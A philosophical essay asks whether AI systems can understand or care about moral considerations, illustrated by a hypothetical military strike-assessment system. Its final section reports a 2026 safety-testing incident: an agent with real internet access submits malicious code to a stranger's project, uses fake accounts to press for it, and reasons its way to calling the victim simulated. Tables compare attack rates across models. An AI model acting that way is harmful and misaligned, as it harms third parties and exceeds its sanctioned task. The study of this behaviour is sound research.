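Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed a similar argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasted reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, with judgement. Smith's *Reckoning and Judgment* describes judgement as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* explains that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, and that judgement still involves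 caring about the world. People with judgement know that a map can be wrong and has to change when it disagrees with the world.

Lucy Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer that is told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects both that the computer fails to notice the swap and that it has no means of distinguishing "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick its user had in mind.

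Something similar could happen to the school. Suppose it has moved across the road since somebody last updated the file. A system that only reckons will protect the building that the file calls a school. Someone with judgement wants to protect the real school and uses the file as a guide that may be out of date. Smith's argument is then:

1. To understand a report about a school, a system must take it to be about the school itself, and so to be something that could be wrong.
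2. A system can do this only if the difference between a right report and a wrong one matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to current AI systems.
4. So current AI systems don't understand reports about schools.

The USB example is a stronger argument against a simple copying program than against a language model. A traveller might also be fooled if someone replaced her suitcase with an identical one, but we can tell she wanted *her* suitcase because she would return the other when she found out. A language model that reads about the swapped USB stick can explain that the file went to the wrong one. A model with access to new images might discover that the school has moved and correct the file.

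Smith could reply that such a system checks its files only because its designers care about accuracy. Mitchell similarly remarks that people hand language models the world "on a silver platter", in text whose writers have already divided it into schools, roads and trucks. But children also learn what a school is from people who already have the concept. If a system kept correcting its picture of the world, even in situations its designers had never considered, it would do what the first premise requires. Anyone who accepts the second premise should then conclude that accuracy matters to the system.

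A review of Smith's book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment*, objects that his standard is so demanding that people often fail it too. It also warns that ideas of intelligence tend to change when machines catch up. Great skill at mental arithmetic was once considered a sign of genius, but people came to see calculation as mindless after machines took it over. The review adds that a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall results, could in principle find that act by calculation, given enough data. This last point doesn't help much with the strike, because Smith is worried about what happens when the data leave out the children.

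A bigger problem with rejecting the distinction between understanding and caring is that Haugeland and Smith require the wrong kind of caring. Haugeland requires readers to care about who they are, as an officer obsessed with promotion does. Smith requires them to care whether their picture of the world is right. An enemy gunner who *wants* to hit the school cares about that, since he will miss if his map is wrong. Both men could understand why the children's deaths count against firing without caring about the children. So even if a being must care about something to understand anything, people may still understand a particular consideration without caring about it.

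### Seeing what a situation requires

John McDowell's argument is about moral considerations in particular. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Another person might know about the friend's trouble and go to the party anyway. McDowell thinks these two people differ in how they see the situation, not only in whether they care. To the kind person, the friend's trouble stands out as the fact to act on, and the pleasure of the party is no longer a reason to leave the friend. McDowell says the friend's trouble has *silenced* the party. Someone who has to weigh the party against the friend, and stays reluctantly, shows self-control, which McDowell distinguishes from virtue.

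McDowell therefore regards kindness as a kind of knowledge, a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. As Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains, this conflicts with the common idea that people can agree on all the facts of a moral case and differ only in their attitudes. If they differ in attitude, on McDowell's view, at least one of them is missing something about the situation. His argument implies the following:

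1. The way a kind person sees a situation is enough to explain why she acts kindly.
2. If an unmoved person could see it in exactly the same way, this would not be enough, and the kind person's action would also depend on something else, such as a desire.
3. So nobody who is unmoved sees the situation in exactly that way.
4. Fully understanding why the friend's trouble counts means seeing the situation in that way.
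5. So nobody who is unmoved fully understands why it counts.

Philosophers influenced by David Hume reject the first premise. They think that knowledge only represents how things are, and that no one is moved to act without a desire. Margaret Little disagrees, and her article *Virtue as knowledge* (1997) addresses objections of this kind. She thinks a single mental state can both represent how things are and move the person who has it. If the kind guest's awareness of her friend's trouble is such a state, it can move her to stay without a separate desire.

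The second premise is open to doubt. A spark can explain a fire in dry grass even though the same spark would have gone out in wet grass. Similarly, the friend's trouble might explain why one guest stayed even though an exhausted guest saw the same thing and went home. McDowell anticipates this objection in a note and replies that obstacles such as competing desires keep people from seeing the situation clearly, rather than keeping a clear view from leading to action. A guest who leaves for a party may perceive the friend's trouble "in a way", but his wish to go clouds his perception.

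McDowell claims that a clear view always leads to action, which implies that people who fail to act don't see clearly. This is plausible about a guest who tells himself that his friend will be fine. It is less plausible about the depressed volunteer who left a refugee family's letter unanswered, since she may be ashamed because she sees their need so clearly. Her case is evidence against McDowell's claim, but not against the weaker claim that a clear view requires caring, because she probably still cares about the family.

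The idea of a clouded view is also hard to apply to the strike system. If the system wants nothing, it has no desire to attack that could cloud its view. McDowell would have to say that it never came close to seeing what the officer sees, and explain why it still gives the same answers she does.

The fourth premise is also open to objection. McDowell allows, for the sake of argument, that a guest could know that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort, and be unmoved. McDowell would say that the guest doesn't see the friend's trouble as the fact that stands out. But on his account, a fact stands out in this way when someone sees it as a reason that silences all others, and he calls the resulting state "essentially practical". If the guest can correctly report that the friend's trouble should settle the matter, and lacks only the inclination to stay, then McDowell has merely redescribed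 caring as a way of seeing.

McDowell's better answer is that nobody can write down what a kind person knows as a set of rules, because even the subtlest rules will sometimes be plainly wrong to follow. An unmoved person who relied on rules would therefore make mistakes that a kind person wouldn't, and the two would differ in what they know. But a language model doesn't rely on a written list of rules either, since it learns from an enormous number of examples. McDowell thinks people also learn morality from examples and rough generalisations, which they have to extend to new cases. If extending them correctly requires caring, indifferent systems should keep making mistakes. In tests so far, models identify moral considerations better than they weigh them, but this doesn't settle whether the mistakes will persist.

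Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, offers a simpler explanation of why the kind guest notices what she does. Desires direct attention, so moral considerations stand out to good people much as food stands out to hungry people. If this is right, caring helps people to see moral considerations but isn't part of seeing them, and something else might direct attention to them instead, just as a health inspector notices the food in a restaurant kitchen without being hungry.

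Silencing isn't a reliable sign of seeing correctly, either. *Virtuous Construal*, which defends McDowell's account, suggests that people who aren't virtuous may experience silencing too. A commander might be so intent on destroying a launcher that the school beside it no longer strikes him as any reason to wait.

### Thin and full understanding

McDowell concedes that an unmoved person may perceive the situation "in a way", which suggests a compromise. Perhaps such a person has a *thin* understanding, made up of abilities like those on Hills's list, and only someone who cares has a *full* understanding.

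People sometimes talk as if understanding required caring. Imagine a doctor who has told many parents that their child has died, and who has always done it gently and known what to say. Then her own son dies, and she says that she had never really understood. We would probably believe her. But she had cared about those parents all along, so she lacked experience. The example supports the idea that understanding takes more than Hills's abilities, but it doesn't show that the missing part is concern.

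Whether the compromise is an alternative to the original distinction depends on what full understanding adds. It might enable people to answer moral questions that a thin understanding can't answer. If so, indifferent people and machines should go on making mistakes in unfamiliar cases, however much they learn. Some studies found slightly poorer judgement in psychopaths when fear or accidents were involved. This fits the prediction, but the differences are small enough to suggest that a thin understanding can answer many moral questions. If an indifferent system stopped making such mistakes, we would have little reason to think its understanding incomplete in this respect.

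Alternatively, someone with only a thin understanding might be able to answer every question correctly, including questions about which considerations should silence others. In that case, "thin understanding" just means understanding, and "full understanding" means understanding together with caring, so the original distinction remains.

Lemelin would object that this again treats caring as a separate ingredient. He may well be right that it isn't separate in people who care. An officer who cares about children probably doesn't register that there is a school and then react, just as a fluent speaker of Finnish doesn't hear a string of sounds and then add a meaning. But a visitor who knows no Finnish hears only the sounds, so two things can be inseparable in one person's experience even though someone else has only one of them. To rule out understanding without caring, Lemelin would need to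 show that the thin kind of understanding isn't understanding at all, and the comparison with Boyle's view of perception doesn't show this.

The case for collapsing the distinction is therefore weaker than it sounds. Caring probably helps people to learn what matters and to notice it, and it may be indispensable for creatures that learn as people do. But none of the arguments shows that a system that learnt differently would have to care about the children before it could understand why their deaths matter.

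### What the commander should make of the report

If Haugeland or Smith is right, the system's answers could still be accurate, but people would have to supply all the understanding. Smith concludes that we should use reckoning systems only when we are prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data they use, every inference they make and every way they classify the world. Somebody at the headquarters would have to answer for the age of the satellite images, what counts as a "school", and each step from these to the conclusion. Nobody can follow every step inside a large language model, so a strict reading of Smith's rule would exclude the system.

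On McDowell's view, it matters how the system describes the choice. Suppose the target is an empty truck. An officer with the right outlook would see no reason to attack it, rather than concluding that the forty children outweigh the truck. A report that compares the two might show that its author doesn't see the situation as she does. However, developers could easily train the system to write "there is no reason to attack", so the wording alone would prove little. Silencing is also less convincing when the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, because a good officer would hardly stop seeing either the children or the city as a reason.

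If there is a thin understanding that sometimes fails, the commander needs to know where it fails. Suppose the school has closed and families now use its playground for funerals. An officer who cared about them might immediately see the harm an attack during a funeral would do, even with no children in class. The system might also identify that harm, or it might report that the original objection no longer applied. The staff could find out by testing it on cases like this one. If it did well, they would have less reason to distrust it on the grounds that its understanding was thin.

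Haugeland said only that machines lack personal involvement "at present", and an essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests that with enough time we might make computers give a damn. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* cites Blake Elias's worry that machines able to care might not care about the same things as we do. If understanding requires caring, a headquarters that wanted a system to understand why the children count would have to accept the risk that it might care more about winning the war, or about its own survival, than about the children.

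## Whether anything can matter to a system that feels nothing

Many people would say that the children's lives can't matter to the strike-assessment system because it feels nothing. Nobody can prove that it feels nothing, but even if that is true, anyone who concludes that nothing matters to it still has to explain what feeling contributes to caring.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It might give money to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel empathy or guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, someone we can properly praise or blame. She thinks the same is true of algorithms, which now make some of the decisions people used to make and, as far as anyone can tell, feel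 nothing.

Part of Véliz's argument is that nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to hurt someone. It needn't be the same kind of pain, so a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. But suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain.

The rest of Véliz's argument is about motivation. She agrees with Hume that beliefs alone don't move people to act morally. Someone who thinks of injuring another person may remember how an injury feels and flinch, which helps to stop them. A machine that felt nothing would at most have a list of "values", perhaps with numbers for their importance, like the targeting program that subtracted 2 points for each child. If a robot offered to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, Véliz would say it was following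 an instruction. The stranger's aching arms would not give the robot a reason to help, since it could neither want to relieve them nor know how they felt.

Véliz supports this by arguing that people can reprogram algorithms but can't persuade them. A killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about its victims, and a chess program can't decide that chess is frivolous and switch itself off. This was a fair description of the programs she discussed, such as those that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. But a language model can refuse a task, give a reason, and change its answer when a user points out something it has overlooked. The reason may still not matter to the model, but critics who say it doesn't need better evidence than an inability to respond to argument.

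She also expects machines to follow rules that match morality only roughly. For example, a rule against making people cry would stop a doctor from vaccinating a child. Programmers could add an exception for vaccinations, but they would soon need others. McDowell made a similar point about rules, but it is less effective against systems that learn from examples.

Some critics say that if a machine behaves exactly like a moral agent, it is one. Véliz mainly worries that this view would let the people who built the machine escape blame for what it did. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, but it has little bearing on whether anything matters to the machine. For example, a dog's owner may be responsible for its bites even though the dog has desires of its own.

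The remaining claim is that nothing would motivate an agent without feelings. If that is right, caring requires feelings, and it becomes important to know what sorts of things can have them.

### Beings that can die

Véliz suspects that only a being with a body could feel, because so much of fear and excitement consists of a racing heart, sweat and goose bumps. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the body a more basic role, arguing in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that things matter to living beings because living beings can cease to exist. A stone lasts if nothing disturbs it, but an animal has to keep taking in food and air and rebuilding itself, or it dies. It therefore has something at stake in whether it finds food or poison.

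Jonas used this idea to criticise the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues, who had claimed in 1943 that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose. Jonas thought the purpose belonged to the people who built and fired it. An organism has to keep going to exist, but a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, so nothing is at stake for it in running well.

Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), using the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacteria must feed to stay alive, and for them more of it is better than less. Thompson doubted that bacteria have experiences, so his account differs from Véliz's. Something could be good or bad from a bacterium's point of view, in a minimal sense, even if the bacterium felt nothing.

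The strike-assessment system fails this test. Technicians keep its computers running and can restart it from a file if they switch it off. But the test doesn't seem to be about caring for others. A bacterium has its own survival at stake and does nothing for anyone else, and a firefighter may risk her life for a child she has never met. Concern for others may have evolved from the needs of creatures that had to protect themselves and their young. That would explain where human caring came from, but it wouldn't show that all caring must have the same origin. We can coherently imagine an immortal village guardian whom nothing can injure and who grieves whenever a child there dies. This suggests that someone can care about others without being in any danger herself.

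### Building a vulnerable machine

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask what might allow machines to care about what they do. Damasio is the neurologist who described Elliot. Homeostasis is how a body keeps its internal states within survivable limits, for instance by shivering when cold. Man and Damasio propose that a machine should regulate itself in a similar way, with self-preservation as its own goal, and use something like feelings to track how well it was doing.

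Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a view in which feelings are signals that something needs repair. On this view, a robot would have to monitor its own condition to have feelings. Soft robotics could provide the materials for a body that does this, and modern machine learning could provide the computing to turn the body's signals into something like feelings.

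In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains how Damasio hopes to make machines safer. A machine might treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesirable actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio, who has patented the idea, wants the machine to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

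Self-preservation alone wouldn't achieve that. A drone designed to preserve itself might fire at a doubtful target sooner than one that wasn't. Linking the machine's own variables to what happens to the children could protect them. Suppose that the strike-assessment system tries to keep its integrity at 100, and that integrity falls to 40 whenever the system approves a plan that it expects to kill children. The system can get back to 100 by finding a better plan, or by concluding, correctly or not, that the children have probably gone home.

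The mathematician David Spivak illustrates this danger in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). He imagines a computer that must look after a patient and succeeds if it detects a heartbeat. The computer could install a machine that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared would notice that the sound was no longer evidence of the patient's condition and would rush to the bedside.

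Spivak expects that someone will eventually build a computer that cares, which he calls a "careputer". He thinks a problem would have to bother it, and that fixing the problem should be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. Evolution had billions of years to produce this arrangement in animals, because those that could easily silence their hunger or pain without dealing with the cause tended to die. Spivak admits he doesn't know how to specify it for a machine. But if someone managed it, and the machine reliably went back to check on a patient, it would be natural to ask why it must also *feel* bothered.

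### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers imagines philosophical Vulcans, conscious creatures that see, think and make decisions but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They are more extreme than the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who have emotions and learn to control them. No known human is like Chalmers's Vulcans. The nearest case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant feelings.

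Chalmers's main concern is whether Vulcans matter morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel. But he also has to consider whether anything matters *to* them. A Vulcan doctor, for example, might conclude that malaria is terrible because of what it does to children. She spends thirty years working on a vaccine, turns down better-paid jobs, and abandons her favourite theory when a trial goes against it. When the vaccine works, she feels no joy, but she records the result and starts planning how to get the vaccine to remote villages.

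Chalmers would say that this doctor has goals, judges them important and acts on those judgements. If caring by definition involves emotion, she doesn't care about the children, but she would still value their lives in some sense. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking". They attribute motivation and pleasure to different systems in the brain and think that each can occur without the other. This is good evidence that people can want things without enjoying them, but weaker evidence that a creature that has never been able to enjoy anything could want things.

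Declan Smithies disagrees with Chalmers and denies that Vulcans have any desires. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, he borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. He just tends to do it. According to Smithies, the man has no reason to turn on radios and doesn't really desire to. Smithies thinks a desire gives someone a reason only because they are disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting what they want. If so, the Vulcan doctor is like the man with the radios, except that her habits are more complicated.

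The obvious difference is that the doctor thinks her work is important. Smithies replies that this belief can't give her a reason, because an unjustified belief can't justify anything and a justified one only passes on the reasons it is based on. Chalmers points out that a similar argument would show that mathematicians need something other than beliefs to justify their beliefs, and says that philosophers have familiar ways of dealing with it. A simpler answer in the doctor's case is that her belief is based on the fact that malaria kills children. If children's deaths are bad, that fact is a good reason whether or not she feels anything about it.

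Smithies mainly argues that Vulcans have no welfare. He may be right that the vaccine does the doctor no good, because nothing can go well or badly for her, but the children could still matter to her. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen also makes emotion or pleasure a condition of desire. A reader objected that this leaves out people's goals and the moral judgements they make with detachment. The doctor has based her whole career on such judgements.

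In response to the Vulcan case, Luke Roelofs looks for a position between Chalmers's and Smithies's. On this view, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it by presenting it with reasons to act. Such states include feelings but may also include conscious judgements that something is worth doing. Smithies reports that Roelofs takes no stand on which kinds of consciousness can motivate in this way, so Vulcans qualify only if their judgements can. Zombies don't qualify, because they have no conscious states.

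Applied to caring, this proposal would require consciousness but not feeling. The children's lives could matter to the Vulcan doctor, because she consciously sees saving them as a reason to act, but they couldn't matter to a zombie doctor who made the same decisions. But it is hard to say what the zombie is missing, apart from consciousness itself. Chalmers's evidence that Vulcans have goals is that they make plans, judge some things important and live accordingly, and a zombie does all of this too, or something indistinguishable from it.

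Smithies objects that if motivation is enough for desire, then zombies have desires, and it becomes hard to explain why they lack moral status. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires without emotion, but he thinks such desires give moral status only to conscious beings. Accepting that zombies have desires poses no problem for the question of caring, because the children might matter to the zombie doctor even if we owed her nothing. Chalmers suspects that things are genuinely meaningful only to conscious beings, and many people will share that intuition. Delon, by contrast, argues in *Agential value* that things can have positive or negative value for a being that isn't sentient.

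### Desire as learning from reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have a theory of desire that doesn't mention feelings. They set it out in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), building on Schroeder's earlier work. They are interested in intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. A mother wants her son to be safe in this way, whereas she wants a new lock on the door only because it will help to keep him safe. According to the theory, she intrinsically desires his safety if it works as a reward for her, which happens as follows:

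1. She can represent the fact that he is safe, by seeing him or thinking about him.
2. When she represents this, her brain compares how things are with how it expected them to be, and produces a learning signal. The signal is positive if things are better than expected and negative if they are worse.
3. The signal changes her. It strengthens or weakens the habits of thought and action that led up to it.
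4. Her son's safety has this effect in its own right, not just because it predicts some other reward.

Suppose his being home by ten is worth 10 units to this mechanism, and she thinks there is an even chance he will be. The expected value is 5 units. If he arrives in time, the signal is 10 − 5 = +5, and if he doesn't, it is 0 − 5 = −5. If she had been certain he would come in time, his arrival would have produced no signal because there was nothing to learn. In people and many other animals, cells that release the chemical dopamine seem to carry a signal like this.

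A reward in this sense is not a pleasure. Arpaly and Schroeder think that desires usually cause pleasure and motivation, so the mother will probably phone her son when he is late and feel glad when he answers. But the desire itself consists in the link between his safety and learning, and a creature could have that link without feeling anything. They also explain moral concern as a matter of desire. Good people have intrinsic desires for things that really are right or good, such as others not suffering, and Huck's concern for Jim could be a desire of this kind.

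Developers train language models with a very similar calculation. Suppose that a model's reports on a certain kind of strike usually score 0.6. It writes one that discusses the school, and the grader gives it 0.9. Because that score is 0.3 higher than usual, the training program makes similar reports more likely. A report that leaves out the school scores 0.4, so the program makes reports like it less likely. This process doesn't by itself show that the model has come to desire the children's safety, or even a high score.

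However, the mother's thought that her son is safe produces the signal that changes her. In ordinary training, the score comes from outside the model, and the model's representation of the children doesn't have to play any part in producing it. If a surgeon altered a patient's brain whenever she liked what he said, he might end up talking constantly about the welfare of children. This wouldn't show that he wanted the surgeon's approval, or that the children's welfare had ever been a reward for him.

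The grader also scores reports rather than what happens to the children. If training made anything a reward, it was a report that mentions children, whether or not those children survive. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's internal numbers once training ends. The mother can still learn from her son's return tomorrow, but news of a strike normally can't change the internal numbers of a model at a headquarters.

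A differently designed system could come closer if it looked at images taken after each strike, worked out whether any children had died, and used that conclusion to generate its own learning signal. If the children's survival had this effect in its own right, the system would seem to meet Arpaly and Schroeder's conditions. Developers sometimes have a model grade its own answers, which goes part of the way, but learning to prefer careful answers doesn't by itself teach the model to prefer that children survive.

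The theory may be too broad. A very simple program that learns to play a video game also generates a learning signal from what it represents, but few people would say that it wants to win. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that such a program has a rudimentary desire, or that it represents too little to have any. The theory may also be too narrow. If a brain injury stopped the Vulcan doctor from learning through reward, but she kept working on the vaccine for the same reasons as before, it would be odd to say that she no longer wanted to save the children.

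Many philosophers define desire by what it leads someone to do. Smithies rejects this view but quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of it, that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A language model could meet this definition even though it fails the reward theory. Training by reward might have left it with a stable disposition to choose plans that spare children, and that disposition would be a desire to spare them, however the model acquired it. Chalmers mentions another proposal, that reward or expected reward is a kind of feeling, but says there is little consensus about it.

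### Goals and moral agency without consciousness

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, including beliefs, desires and goals. They start from what any user can observe, such as that it understands and answers questions. They infer the rest from ordinary connections between mental states. For instance, answering a question is an intentional act, and someone who knows the answer must have beliefs. They insist that they aren't functionalists, since they treat ChatGPT's conversation as evidence that it has a mind and don't define a mind by what it does.

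Cappelen and Dever also try to remove some reasons for doubting that a language model has a mind. They answer the objection that a model is just predicting text by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still money. They argue that strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, because children give irrelevant answers and burst into tears on the orders of an imaginary friend, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

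Sceptics will question the starting point, since a ticket machine can "answer" a passenger who asks for the next train to Leeds without having any intentions. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that people who say ChatGPT understands questions are not speaking loosely or pretending. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, having a goal of answering questions is very different from caring about children.

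One can also think consciousness is unnecessary and still deny that current systems have goals. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without consciousness could be a moral agent, but that existing AI systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. Semler reaches this conclusion on two approaches to the mind. Interpretivists think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, while representationalists think it needs internal states that stand for things and play the right roles. Semler also finds that existing systems have only minimal moral competence. The thesis dates from January 2025, so someone would have to apply these tests again to newer agents.

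Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower standard in 2004. On their view, which they called "mind-less morality", something can be a moral agent and accountable for a harm because it is the source of the harm. It needs suitable intentions only to be morally *responsible*. One of their conditions is that the agent can change its state without direct outside influence. Véliz objects that tornadoes also act without human help, and that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent if nobody could praise or blame it. Semler instead distinguishes agents that can act wrongly but are not fit to be blamed from agents that can also be responsible.

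Some functional accounts avoid the question of what matters to a system. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes ten criteria for judging language models that make morally important decisions, such as sensitivity to context, openness to correction and moral imagination. Brophy illustrates them with a self-driving public bus. But he assumes that the models only simulate moral agency, and his standard is whether their behaviour reliably resembles that of a good person. This standard could help a city choose a bus, but a bus that met it might still not care about its passengers.

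### Whether a functional account keeps the distinction

Even if mattering is just a way in which understanding guides action, understanding a moral consideration still differs from caring about it, because a system can represent a fact without using it to decide what to do. Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity inside the strike-assessment system that appears whenever children are near a target. This pattern might influence only the paragraph about civilian harm, or it might also influence which plans the system recommends and whether it asks for more images.

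The engineers could find out by suppressing the pattern while the system works, much as researchers altered the model's internal representation of the Othello board. If the paragraph about the children disappears but the system recommends the same plans in the same order, the pattern was affecting what the system wrote but not what it recommended. If the plan that spares the school drops from first place to fifth, the pattern was guiding the recommendation. In the first case, the system might still have most of the abilities on Hills's list, because it could explain why the children counted and answer questions about similar cases. On a functional account, the system could therefore have understood that the children counted without this mattering to it.

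The children can change the system's recommendation without mattering to it for their own sake. The officer who feared an inquiry also changed his plan because of the school. Suppose the engineers find a second pattern, which appears when the system expects a grader to disapprove. If they suppress this pattern and the children stop affecting the recommendation, the children mattered only as a source of disapproval. If the system still protects them, that is evidence that it wasn't doing so for approval. If anyone could perform the same kind of test on people, it would distinguish the man who ran into the burning house for a reward from someone who wanted the child to live.

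These experiments are hard to interpret. A pattern that the engineers label "children" might instead respond to the word "school", and so would not respond to the pupils changing buses. Suppressing the pattern could damage something else the system needs for ranking plans. The system could also store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy has no effect. Engineers would need to compare the results with what the system does when it could protect children nobody has mentioned.

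Relying on impressions instead would be risky. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In two of the studies, people rated an AI system, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it more moral. Myers and Everett accept that more capable systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions at present, but they attribute this largely to developers' efforts in safety training. Headquarters staff who admired a well-written report might credit the system with a concern for children that it didn't have.

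Véliz would not accept that anything mattered to a system just because it passed all these tests. She would say that a system that felt nothing was only a better zombie. But a true zombie would behave exactly like someone who felt horror at the children's deaths, and would be just as likely to look for a second school. Its lack of feeling might still make a great difference to whether we could wrong it, or whether punishing it had any point.

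Véliz also doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine, because she thinks systems without feelings will keep making moral mistakes that people wouldn't. Damasio's proposal likewise assumes that machines need some sense of their own vulnerability to behave well towards others. Both may be right, since feelings are how evolution made animals attend to their needs and their young. But these are predictions about how machines will behave, and a machine that felt nothing and still went out of its way to protect people would be evidence against them.

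## What AI models do with the moral considerations they recognise

Suppose that the strike-assessment system writes that the school weighs heavily against the attack. A week later the headquarters lets it schedule attacks itself, and it schedules this one. Such a difference between what an agent says is right and what it does when it has to act is a judgement-action gap. Researchers now measure these gaps in language models. A gap doesn't by itself show that the children don't matter to the system, because at least four things could explain it:

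- The system failed to connect what it knew with what it was doing. It can explain the objection when someone asks, but the objection never came up while it was arranging fuel and timing.
- It took the children into account and gave more weight to destroying the launcher.
- It took the situation for a test or a simulation, and concluded that no children were there.
- It had the information about the children while it was planning, but the information had no influence on the plan.

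People who care about children can still fail to act on that concern because they overlook something, have stronger reasons to do something else, or mistake a real emergency for a drill. But if information about children never influences an agent's plans, it is harder to say that the agent cares about them on any of the accounts discussed earlier.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into computers. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used this access to submit a malicious change to a stranger's software project, and it created fake accounts to press for the change to be approved. This was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tries to reach a target through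 software the target uses.

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

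In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the project's maintainer a "persona", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading suggestions of a simulation, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet so that it could harm nobody, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

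After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack, and it did so in every run even with all 16 clarifications. When the investigators added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

So Mythos 5 could stop, and it did so far more often when given an instruction than when given facts about a person. Perhaps it cared about instructions but not about the maintainer. But the instruction also spared it from having to work out that it should stop. A tired lorry driver who would obey a sign telling him to turn back might read that a bridge can't bear heavy vehicles and drive on without thinking of his own lorry.

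When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, although many human programmers use Claude. In some answers it argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a real stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. The model's moral knowledge did influence its reasoning here, but in the wrong direction, because it treated the wrongness of the attack as evidence that there was no real person to harm.

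Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that allow a model to finish its task. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know the details of the training.

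Mythos 5 may therefore have taken the situation for an exercise, but this is a weak defence. An agent that cared about the maintainer would have wanted to find out whether they were real, just as the targeting program that counted unlisted children had a reason to check for a missing school. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This suggests that the models more likely failed to connect the task with the harm than decided the task was worth it, although a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

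### Whether newer models have improved

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and examined why it refrained in the other cases.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or outside the task |
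| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or outside the task |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the opportunity were better. Opus 5.5's reasons are more reassuring, but the investigators counted "harmful" and "outside the task" as one category, so the figures don't show whether it held back to protect a person or to keep to the terms of an exercise.

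Opus 5.5 also did better on the other test. It never attacked in the reconstruction of the July incident, while the other six models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that this would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three.

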